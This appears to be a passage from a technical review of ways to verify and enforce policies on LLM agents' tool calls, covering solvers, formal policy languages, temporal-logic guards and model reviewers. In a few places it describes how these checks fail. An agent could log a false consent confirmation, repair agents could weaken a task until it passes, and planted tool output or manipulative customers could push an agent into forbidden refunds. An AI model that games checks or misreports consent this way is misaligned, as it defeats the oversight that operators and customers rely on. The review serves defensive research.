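*HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar information to plan. It represents the tools as a hypergraph, in which each tool links the whole set of fields it needs to the set it produces. An arrow from `find_order` to `issue_refund` in an ordinary graph wouldn't show which output fills which input, or that the refund tool needs an amount as well as an ID. Experts annotated the links between fields. GPT-4o then proposed additional conditions and effects that aren't fields, such as being logged in, and people checked them.

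A model first splits the request into subtasks and suggests a final tool for each. Ordinary code then works backwards from that tool. At each stage it computes what is still missing:

$$\text{missing} = \text{inputs needed} \setminus (\text{facts on record} \cup \text{outputs of chosen tools})$$

For Ana's refund, the order ID and the total are missing at first. The code adds `find_order`, which produces both and needs only an email address already on record, so nothing else is missing and the search stops. If the record had held both from earlier in the conversation, the code would have skipped the lookup.

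The evaluation used AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps where an agent might have to find out which roommates owe money and send them reminders. With GPT-4o, the system completed 63.1% of the normal test tasks and 35.7% of the harder ones, compared with 48.8% and 30.2% for ReAct. It also beat ReAct on both sets with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the graph, because two of the paper's tables conflict. One gives 44.6% on the normal set for an ordinary planner–executor system and 63.1% for HyperAgent. The other gives 63.1% for the planner–executor system and 67.1% for HyperAgent. The graph therefore adds either 18.5 points or 4 points to ordinary planning. The planner–executor system's four scores in the second table are identical to HyperAgent's in the first, which suggests a copying error, but the paper doesn't show which figures are right. Performance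 fell when Zhai and colleagues removed the graph from either the planning or the execution stage.

### Letting a solver find the plan

In HyperAgent, a model still decides what the subtasks are. In other systems, the model only describes the problem, and a solver or classical planner does the whole search. A checker depends on the model to produce a valid plan, whereas a solver searches for one itself and can sometimes prove that none exists.

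An early demonstration is Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with a budget and requirements for transport, meals and rooms. The model turned each request into code for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical constraints. The table compares this with two ways of having the model write the plan:

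| Who finds the plan | Model | Plans that met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
| The model alone | o1-preview | 10.0% |
| The model, with outside checks and feedback (LLM-Modulo) | GPT-4 Turbo | 20% |
| The model, with outside checks and feedback (LLM-Modulo) | o1-preview | 65% |
| The solver | Mistral Large | 66.7% |
| The solver | GPT-4 | 93.3% |
| The solver | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% |

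On the larger test set of 1,000 requests, Claude 3 Opus with the solver reached 93.9%. These models are old, so their scores for planning alone are weak evidence about current models, but the contrast between the methods is still useful. Checking helped o1-preview far more than GPT-4 Turbo, as one would expect if the model has to find the valid plan. GPT-4 did very well once it only had to state the constraints.

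However, the prompts contained three worked examples with handwritten solver code, which covered almost every kind of step the benchmark requires. A solver's guarantee also applies only to the constraints it is given. With Mistral Large, between 3% and 8% of the plans the system delivered were wrong.

When no plan exists, the solver can identify conflicting constraints, such as a flight between two cities with no connection. The model then suggests a change to the request. Within 20 rounds, Hao and colleagues' system turned an average of 82% of 39 impossible requests for international trips into feasible ones. The average covers six simulated users, one who agreed to every suggestion and five who each refused to give up one thing. Without the solver, the average was 25%. Search can also take too long, and about 1.3% of the TravelPlanner requests hit the 30-minute limit.

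#### A trained controller around a classical planner

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, June 2026) describes HALO, a system that applies the same division of labour to PDDL, a standard language for describing actions by their preconditions and effects. A model first drafts the problem in PDDL. Fast Downward, a classical planner, then looks for a plan, and VAL, a separate program, validates it. If either step fails, a controller picks one of 21 agents to repair the draft or the plan, and the cycle repeats.

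Earlier versions used a large commercial model as the controller. Mangannavar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for this role, using only past runs that ended in a valid plan, and added three fixed rules for obvious cases.

| Controller | PlanBench | Natural Plan | Classical puzzles | Controller's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 91.6% | 51.5% | 93.0% | $0.18–0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 97.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% (on a subset) | $0.06–0.08 |
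| HALO | 94.9% | 88.8% | 95.8% | $0.004 |

Every row used the same planner, validator and set of repair agents, but the choice of controller changed the score on Natural Plan, a set of meeting and trip scheduling problems, by as much as 40 points. The controller still matters with a sound planner because something has to get the problem description into a usable state. HALO had trained on the same kinds of problem, and its success rate was up to about 8 points lower on kinds it hadn't seen.

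"Success" here means that VAL accepts the plan for the final PDDL description, which the agents themselves wrote. One repair agent widens the definitions of predicates so that missing preconditions hold, and another adds starting facts that it infers from the request. Either agent could make an impossible task solvable by changing the task. TravelPlanner scores the finished trip against the benchmark's own constraints, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable. Mangannavar and colleagues' figures may overstate how often the plan does what the person asked for.

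### Missing facts, wrong contracts and wrong goals

A checker can only compare a call with the facts it has. In Ana's case, a colleague might have refunded the order by phone a minute earlier, and the record would still list it as delivered. One remedy is to look at the real state just before each call. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Its checker works out which files, modules and functions a command relies on, and looks for them in the live workspace.

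In 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent, about 8% of calls relied on something that wasn't there. On a test set of 2,508 calls, 94% of the checker's warnings were right, and its F1 score of 0.817 implies that it caught about 72% of the bad calls. Agents repaired at least 95% of the calls it flagged. In live runs on 79 tasks, the agent used 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens with the checker, but solved no more tasks. This fits the ToolGate results. A missing file soon produces an error message anyway, so catching it early mostly saves the agent some wasted steps.

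Checkers also differ in what they do when they can't determine whether a fact holds. Shan and colleagues' checker lets the call through, which avoids false alarms and carries little risk in a workspace where a failed command usually does no damage. The checker in the refund example blocks the call until the agent has looked up the order, which is safer when nobody can undo the action.

The contract itself may be wrong. In one of the worked examples in *ToolGate*, a user asks about the weather in New York, and the tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition also requires a humidity reading, so the system rejects the result and calls another weather service. This added only one call, but without a second service the task would have failed even though the first result answered the user's question.

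Perhaps more often, a contract is incomplete. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. These contracts cover calls to the model rather than to a tool, but the problem is the same. In 82% of the places, the program had checks both before and after the call. But 63% of the constraints the researchers expected were missing or too weak, and only 5.3% of the places satisfied all of them.

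A call can satisfy a complete and correct contract and still serve the wrong goal. Suppose W1042, the order that `find_order` returned, was for a toaster, and Ana bought the kettle a week earlier. The refund would still pass every test in the example. The shop could add a precondition that the item in the order matches the item in the complaint. But the complaint is free text, so a model would have to read it and enter "kettle" in the record. If the model misreads the message, the checker will compare the call with the wrong item.

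## Can written policies be turned into logic and enforced before each call?

The contracts for two refund tools fit in a small table, but a company's policy is usually a long document written for human staff. The τ² airline policy, for example, is 1,242 words long. Code can enforce such a policy only after somebody turns it into rules a program can evaluate.

### A cancellation rule in logic

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used an SMT solver for this. The TravelPlanner system used such a solver to search for a whole trip. Here it answers one question about one call: can the policy, the known facts and the statement "this call is allowed" all be true together? The method works as follows:

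1. In advance, an expert writes the policy as logical statements. For each tool, the expert also lists the variables that need values and names the one that must be true for the call to run.
2. When the agent proposes a call, a language model reads the conversation and fills in the values.
3. The software passes everything to Z3, a widely used solver.
4. If the statements can all be true (they are "satisfiable"), the call runs. If not, the software blocks it and sends the agent a smallest set of statements that conflict. The agent can replan up to three times before control returns to the user.

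Suppose a customer wants to cancel an uninsured economy ticket bought nine days ago, and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight. The policy permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so a translator might write

$$\text{hours} \le 24 \rightarrow \text{allowed}$$

The software fills in hours = 216 and adds that `allowed` is true. Neither conflicts with the rule, which places no condition on bookings older than 24 hours, so the solver returns "satisfiable" and the cancellation goes through.

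A human reader takes "within 24 hours" to mean "and not later, unless another ground applies". In logic, the translator has to write out that converse with every ground in it, since "allowed → hours ≤ 24" alone would also forbid cancelling a business fare:

$$\text{allowed} \leftrightarrow (\text{hours} \le 24 \ \lor\ \text{airline cancelled} \ \lor\ \text{business fare} \ \lor\ \text{insurance covers the reason})$$

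All four grounds are false for this customer, so `allowed` must be false too, which contradicts the added statement. The software blocks the call and returns the rule and the four facts, so the agent can explain to the customer why none of the grounds applies.

Even this formula is incomplete, because the same policy bars the agent from helping once the customer has flown any part of the trip.

Once every variable has a value, ordinary code could evaluate the formula just as well. A solver can also work with unknown values, but this is risky because if the booking time were missing, the solver could set it to three hours and approve the call.

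### The test on airline tasks

Winston and colleagues ran the 50 τ² airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer and GPT-4o filling in the facts. About half of the agent's write calls (those that change the database) were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it.

The checker improved precision, but the agent also made fewer correct write calls with it. Overall success was slightly higher and fell less over repeated attempts, dropping by 26% from pass^1 to pass^4, compared with 40% for the baseline.

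The remaining 29% may include calls that broke no rule but were wrong for the customer, because the paper compares write calls with the ones each task expected. Other invalid calls may have broken a rule but were not blocked because of a faulty translation or a misread fact.

### Four attempts at a translation

Winston and colleagues had hoped to automate the translation. They describe four attempts:

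| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A model writes the solver code directly | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also gets Z3's error messages and repairs its code | Valid code of 50 to 60 lines that leaves out many essential rules |
| An automated-reasoning tool in Amazon's Bedrock service | About 600 lines covering around 95% of the policy, according to a model acting as judge, but with many rules too weak |
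| The same tool with custom prompts, then manual review and tuning | The version used in the test |

The 24-hour mistake comes from the third attempt. It also shows why the repair loop in the second attempt wasn't enough. Z3 reports an error when code is malformed, but not when a rule is missing or too weak. People had to compare the encoding with the policy, define missing variables, convert timestamps and tighten the rules.

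They found some of the weak rules by running the benchmark and seeing what got through. That is sensible engineering, but it means they tuned the encoding on the tasks they then used to test it. A new set of customers would probably expose more gaps.

#### Giving the model less to write

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) had more success with automation by giving the model much less freedom. People first prepare a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", each with code to evaluate it. The model only matches sentences in the policy to these conditions and to tools. It goes through the document five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in a majority of the passes.

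For the airline policy, a 26-billion-parameter model proposed 79 candidate rules. The compiler merged 42 duplicates, dropped 3 that lacked a majority, rejected 24 that couldn't work, and kept 10. Of the rejected rules, 11 applied to every tool and couldn't be narrowed, 8 relied on an argument the tool doesn't have, and 5 required a step no airline tool can perform.

A plausible translation of a policy can make an agent unusable. One retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The compiler repaired the rule without a solver, by comparing it with a table of which tools can satisfy which conditions.

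Such checks find rules that can't function, but they don't catch a working rule that means the opposite of the policy. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations from an agent without the rules. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

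With the final rules enforced, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Airline agents also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, yet their task success improved. These percentages count breaches of a reference set of rules, so they aren't comparable with Winston and colleagues' 29%. They also depend on how the rules are interpreted. Under a more lenient reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation, the airline baseline falls to 36.8%.

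*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes another airline experiment, in which a model wrote 16 rules for denying calls in one go. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. Translation may have become easier as models improved, but the target language probably matters too. A short list of reasons to deny a call leaves less room for the 24-hour mistake than a full logical model does.

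### Where the facts come from

Even with a correct translation, Winston and colleagues' guarantee holds only if GPT-4o interprets the conversation correctly. Suppose the customer with the nine-day-old ticket says, "I only booked it yesterday." If GPT-4o uses this claim instead of the database record, it enters 20 hours and the solver approves the cancellation.

Later systems avoid this step. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reads them from the live database and blocks the call if the data is missing or malformed. An instruction hidden in a tool's output, such as "the customer has already agreed", therefore has no effect.

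Sankar and colleagues' policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The researchers then proved that, for any history of calls, the checker's verdict matches the logical meaning of the policy. The guarantee holds if the facts are accurate and every consequential call goes through the checker. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) rely on the same two conditions but write policies in Datalog, a database query language.

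On τ², with five Qwen models, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the Lean checker and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the checker. With it, task success was 68.9% when a blocked agent was told only that the call hadn't run, and 70.9% when the agent was also told which rule the call broke and given a hint.

The proof covers only the formalised parts of the policy. When a model judged the runs against the original prose, it flagged violations in 9.7% of runs without the checker and 6.5% of runs with the checker and hints. These figures are rough, because the judge was one of the five models under test and makes mistakes, but they suggest that much of the policy lay outside the formal rules.

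### How much of a policy can code enforce?

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for enforceable rules in 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. In 61% of them, the agent gets no safety policy, and in another 24% it gets only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without a definition of unsafe. Someone has to decide what such goals mean before translating them into a check.

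They then went through three policies sentence by sentence: the τ² airline policy, one for a car's voice assistant (CAR-bench), and one for an assistant that handles medical records (MedAgentBench). Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). For the airline and car policies, which came with their benchmarks, it could enforce 59 of 69 (86%). For the medical policy, it could enforce 34 of 57 (60%), but that policy is the least realistic of the three because language models wrote it.

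Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 can be enforced simply by validating the call's arguments, enforcing a schema, requiring a confirmation or using a fixed reply. The other five need temporal logic or a way to track where information came from.

The requirements that code can't enforce fall into four groups:

- Tone and manner, such as staying neutral.
- Bans on made-up information.
- Procedures for the conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's.
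- Rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks".

A company can sometimes replace a vague rule with a cruder one that is enforceable. Hong and colleagues, for example, suggest unlocking the compensation tools only when the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The tools would then stay locked for a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

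To measure the effect on agents, they wrapped the benchmarks' tools in code that enforces the rules. Without that code, the agents had the same policy in their prompts and often broke it:

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, without → with checks | p-value for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ² airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% | 0.18 |
| τ² airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% | 1.00 |
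| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% | below 0.01 |

With the checks on, violations were necessarily zero, because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. CAR-bench's own policy score, which relies partly on a model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97, which is some outside evidence that the checks improved compliance.

The task success results are encouraging but uneven. The airline gains could be due to chance. In the medical benchmark, agents with the original, more general tools already solved 64% of tasks, and the rise to 67% isn't statistically significant. There is no sign that the checks made agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message naming the broken rule gives the agent a chance to find a permitted alternative before it finishes with the wrong result.

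One of their checks also relies on an unverified fact. The protected cancellation tool compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the model supplies. If the model copies that ID from the reservation instead of getting it from the customer, the check passes for anyone.

### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. A shop may require its agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, the rule is

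$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{verified})$$

**G** means "at every point in the run" and **O** ("once") means "at some point up to now". When the agent proposes a refund, the checker searches the earlier part of the run for a successful verification. A real rule would also require both events to involve the same person, so that verifying Ana doesn't permit a refund to Ben.

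A simple rule like this needs no special logic, since a program could set a flag after verification and test it before each refund. Temporal logic is more useful when there are many such rules, or when they must match particular orders and customers. Hong and colleagues found that few rules need it, but agents can break those few often. Of the 1,702 calls that the Lean checker stopped on τ², about a quarter came too early, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. Some of these calls broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's policy.

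Other rules require something to happen later, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". No single call can break this rule, because the citation might still come, so a checker can judge it only when the run ends.

#### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of tool calls while the model is writing a call. For example, a developer can require that the agent call `find_user_id_by_email` before `get_order_details`, and that the user it returned own the order. Agent-C translates the rules and the run so far into logic, and the Z3 solver tests whether the run could still comply if the new call went ahead.

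Unlike token masking, Agent-C lets the model finish the call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model try again from there. Retrying this way requires access to the model's token probabilities, so with commercial models Agent-C has to request a whole new reply.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench. They measured conformance, the share of runs with no violation, and utility, the share of runs that completed the task without a violation. Conformance with Agent-C was 100% in every case.

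| Model | Retail conformance, unguarded | Retail utility, unguarded → Agent-C | Airline conformance, unguarded | Airline utility, unguarded → Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

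The small models gained most, as expected from their low conformance. The stronger models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 points, which in the airline domain is one to three tasks out of 50. But an unguarded run that solves the task while breaking a rule scores zero utility, so the table overstates how many more tasks the agents could finish.

With Qwen3-32B in the retail domain, the older rule-based system AgentSpec reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility. DynaGuard, a small model that judges each call against the written policy, reached 77.1% conformance and 9.6% utility. AgentSpec beat Agent-C on utility once, by 38.7% to 35.8%, with the same model in the airline domain.

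Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules, for example by sending a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of these tasks without protection and in none with Agent-C.

Checking calls is more important than rewriting them during generation. With Qwen3-8B, a version of Agent-C that requested new replies instead of backtracking still had 100% conformance, though its utility was 5.6 points lower in the retail domain and 2.5 points lower in the airline domain. The main benefit of backtracking was that it roughly halved the number of output tokens. With Qwen3-32B, the full system averaged 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 for an unguarded agent.

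Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also write the retail rules from the prose policy. Qwen3-8B had the same conformance and utility with those rules as with the hand-written ones. This was one test with one model and one policy, but it went much better than Winston and colleagues' early attempts.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never adds a call that breaks the rules. As with the Lean checker, the proof covers only the recorded events. For actions that need the customer's consent, the agent records the approval by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. If it calls this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the record looks compliant and the action can go ahead.

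#### AgentLTL

In *AgentLTL* (2026), Elkoussy and Perez use one set of temporal rules to measure agents, block their calls and train them. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weight of the rules it satisfies divided by the total weight. The test tasks are procedures such as "process each item in this list, using one tool for even numbers and another for odd". The tools do simple arithmetic, so the correct answer and the correct sequence of calls are known.

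All seven models did worst on ordering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the rules come from one reference run and arithmetic tools have no side effects. With refunds, the order can matter even when the final state is right.

Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of enforcing the rules. "Block and warn" stops a bad call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it. "Soft block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The figures are average compliance scores:

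| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The warning helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had been most compliant without it. Ending the run left three models worse off than they were with no enforcement, because a stopped agent can't complete the remaining steps. So the response to a violation can matter as much as detecting it. Average accuracy rose by only about two percentage points with warnings, though compliance often rose much more.

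Qwen3-4B was trained on 300 simplified examples, with rewards for compliance, correct answers and similarity to the reference run. On the full benchmark, its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On types of procedure absent from the training set, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Compliance made up half of the reward, and no training run left it out, so much of the gain could have come from the other two parts.

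### Checking the controller before it runs

All these systems check a call only after the agent proposes it. If a developer has laid out the controller as a graph of steps, symbolic checks can test some rules earlier. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to the controller itself. It reads workflows built in AutoGen, LangGraph, CrewAI or Google's Agent Development Kit and converts each one to a graph in a common format. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and each arrow is a permitted transition.

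Six checks test the graph's structure, for example whether every step can lead to an exit. In one workflow for sorting email, the developer had added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but never connected it to the step that sends them. Agentproof found the dead end and printed the path to it. A test run would have found it only if the test included a normal-priority message.

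Agentproof turns each rule about the order of steps into a small state machine that tracks whether the rule has been broken. It then explores every combination of workflow step and machine state. If any path leads to the "broken" state, the workflow could violate the rule. In one workflow, this revealed that a human review was missing after a draft email, which ten random simulated runs had not detected.

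Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows. Five had a structural defect, and ten had no step for human approval. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and planted typical mistakes, so these rates can't be used to estimate how common these problems are in real systems. The workflow graphs had only 5 to 12 steps, but the structural checks took about a tenth of a second even on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

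The method covers only what the graph shows. It can confirm that a review step comes before a refund step on every path, but it can't check whether the refund is for the right order. It also treats every branch as possible, which may produce false alarms. In an AutoGen group chat where a model picks the next speaker, almost any order of speakers is possible, so an advance check could rule out very little. It could rule out much more in a workflow with fixed paths.

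Translating policies into logic remains a problem here too. Xavier and colleagues include an example policy meant to ensure that software deployments have approval, but they write it as "deploy, then eventually approve", so a workflow that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards would pass.

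## Is a coded check better than a second model acting as reviewer?

Contracts and formal policies need someone to write down the rules. A model reviewer needs only a prompt, such as "check this refund against the policy". It can also judge things that are hard to code, like whether the item in Ana's order is the one she is complaining about. But the reviewer is also a language model, and it may misread her message the same way the agent did.

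### Shared errors and wrong specifications

Suppose an agent proposes a wrong call 20% of the time. The share of calls that are wrong and still get past the reviewer is

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If an agent gets 20% of its calls wrong and the reviewer accepts a fifth of those, 4% of all calls are errors that get through. If the reviewer would make the same mistakes as the agent, it might accept 70% of the wrong calls, which raises the share to 14%. A reviewer that is good at catching other models' mistakes can therefore be bad at catching this agent's.

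*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. This overlap was substantially larger for models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and for models that were individually more accurate. Part of it may arise because some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so any good model is more likely to choose them. Still, although a stronger reviewer makes fewer errors, those it makes are more likely to match a strong agent's.

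*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds the same overlap between ordinary language models and "decision models", a different kind of model judge, when both grade work against a rubric. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier model. The developer of one decision model warns that it may read scope and negation too literally. Language models told to watch for both problems still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors.

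A coded check doesn't misread messages, but if its rule is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time, as did the formula that approved a cancellation nine days after booking. If a model writes the check, its misunderstanding of the task can end up in the code. For example, a model that treats every economy fare as refundable will write a test that accepts those refunds. The choice is therefore often between having a model judge each case and having a model write a rule once.

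### GPT-4 as its own reviewer

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested self-review on puzzles with exact checkers. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it has to plan how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

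GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to judge it. If the verdict was "wrong", the criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the reviewer with ordinary code. In a final version, they gave no feedback at all and sent the same prompt up to 15 times until the code accepted an answer. Each figure is the share of 100 problems solved:

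| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Code says only "wrong" | Code names the first error | Code, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-review helped in Blocksworld but hurt performance in the other domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the system kept discarding good answers and ended on worse ones. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

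Sampling alone doesn't explain the gains from the coded check. Taking the most common of 15 answers gave 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks, hardly better than a single attempt. The extra attempts helped only when there was a way to identify a correct one. Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback makes little difference. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%.

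GPT-4 is now an old model, and few real tasks have an exact checker. But review is still unreliable with newer models. In Kim and colleagues' team experiments, having a coordinating model review the other agents' work did not change average success.

### VERIMAP: a planner that also writes the tests

Most tasks come without a checker, so Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, had the planner write one for each step. Their system, VERIMAP, works like this:

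1. The planner, GPT-4.1, splits the task into a graph of subtasks. For each one it writes instructions, names the inputs and outputs, and writes a set of tests.
2. The executor, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, works through the subtasks one at a time in a ReAct loop and returns each result as JSON. It never sees the overall task.
3. The verifier runs all the tests. A Python test might assert that the output is a list of integers, or that a function handles an empty input. A natural-language test is an instruction to GPT-4o-mini, for example to make sure that a summary mentions certain terms. If any test fails, the subtask fails.
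4. The executor then tries again with the error trace or the model's explanation, for up to three attempts in total.
5. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the failed plan and a record of what went wrong, and writes a new plan. Work restarts from the beginning. The system gives up after five plans.

One of the test problems asks whether there is a real number x that can never solve this equation, whatever the value of a:

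$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

Solving for a gives

$$a = -\frac{x^4 + x^3 - 2x^2}{x^4 - 3x^2 - 4}$$

VERIMAP's Python test caught an algebra error that a model reviewer in a rival system accepted. The executor had answered x = 2 and x = −2, the two values where the denominator is zero. Only 2 is correct, because the numerator is also zero at −2, and substituting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, which holds for every a. After the Python test failed, the executor corrected its answer.

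The example slightly overstates the Python test's advantage. VERIMAP's plan had passed the original equation to that step, whereas the model reviewer received only the fraction's zeros from the previous step. The reviewer might also have caught the mistake if it had been given the equation.

#### Results with GPT-4.1 as planner

Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with single ReAct agents and with two simpler planning systems. One had a planner and executor but no checks. The other added a model reviewer, also GPT-4o-mini, which compared each output with the subtask's instructions. BigCodeBench-Hard and HumanEval are programming tests, Olympiads has competition mathematics problems, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MultiHopRAG has questions that require information from several news articles.

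| System | BigCodeBench-Hard | Olympiads | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o-mini | 27.03% | 25.0% | 61.2% | 81.10% | 90.0% |
| ReAct, GPT-4.1 | 36.49% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 90.24% | 91.8% |
| Planner only | 28.38% | 21.4% | 67.0% | 78.88% | 57.2% |
| Planner with model reviewer | 28.38% | 29.0% | 77.6% | 88.96% | 87.0% |
| VERIMAP | 40.54% | 41.2% | 78.2% | 93.92% | 93.6% |

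On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the problems alone but 57.2% when it had to follow GPT-4.1's unchecked plan. Adding a model reviewer recovered most of that loss but made no difference on BigCodeBench-Hard.

VERIMAP came first on all five tests, sometimes narrowly. It beat GPT-4.1 with ReAct by three of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and two of 500 on Olympiads, but it beat the model reviewer by about 12 points on each. On MultiHopRAG, it beat the model reviewer by only 0.6 points. VERIMAP made 7.36 natural-language checks per task there and only 0.25 Python checks, so it was also working mostly as a model reviewer, with criteria from the planner.

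The error rates help explain the programming result. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the model reviewer passed a wrong program in 71.6% of tasks, every task its system got wrong. VERIMAP did so in 23.0%, but it also rejected correct work in 21.6% of tasks, which the model reviewer never did. Requiring every test to pass makes such false rejections more likely as the number of tests grows, and VERIMAP ran about 14 Python tests per task on this benchmark. If each of 14 tests wrongly failed 2% of correct outputs, independently of the others, about a quarter of correct outputs would fail at least one.

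On Olympiads, VERIMAP passed a wrong answer in 55.4% of runs and solved only 41.2%. This is another case of the specification problem, because a test can easily confirm that an answer is a positive integer, but the planner often needs to be able to solve the problem to confirm that it is the right one.

#### What the design can't separate

The main comparison is between planner-written tests, many of them in Python, and a generic model reviewer, but the two differ in more than the use of code. VERIMAP's criteria come from GPT-4.1, while the reviewer has only the subtask's instructions and is the same weak model as the executor, so it is prone to the shared errors described above. To isolate the effect of code, Xu and colleagues would have had to run VERIMAP with natural-language tests only or give the rival system GPT-4.1 as reviewer, but they did neither.

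In the single-pass runs, a failed test triggers neither a retry nor a new plan, so the verdicts can't affect the score. VERIMAP still led the system with the reviewer on Olympiads by 32.0% to 23.6%, which is 8.4 points of its eventual 12.2-point lead. Those 8.4 points must come from something other than rejecting bad outputs, perhaps from clearer plans, since a planner that has to write tests must decide exactly what each step should produce. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the single-pass lead was only 2.7 points, and the other 9.5 appeared once the system acted on failed tests. The evidence that the tests themselves help is therefore much stronger in programming than in mathematics.

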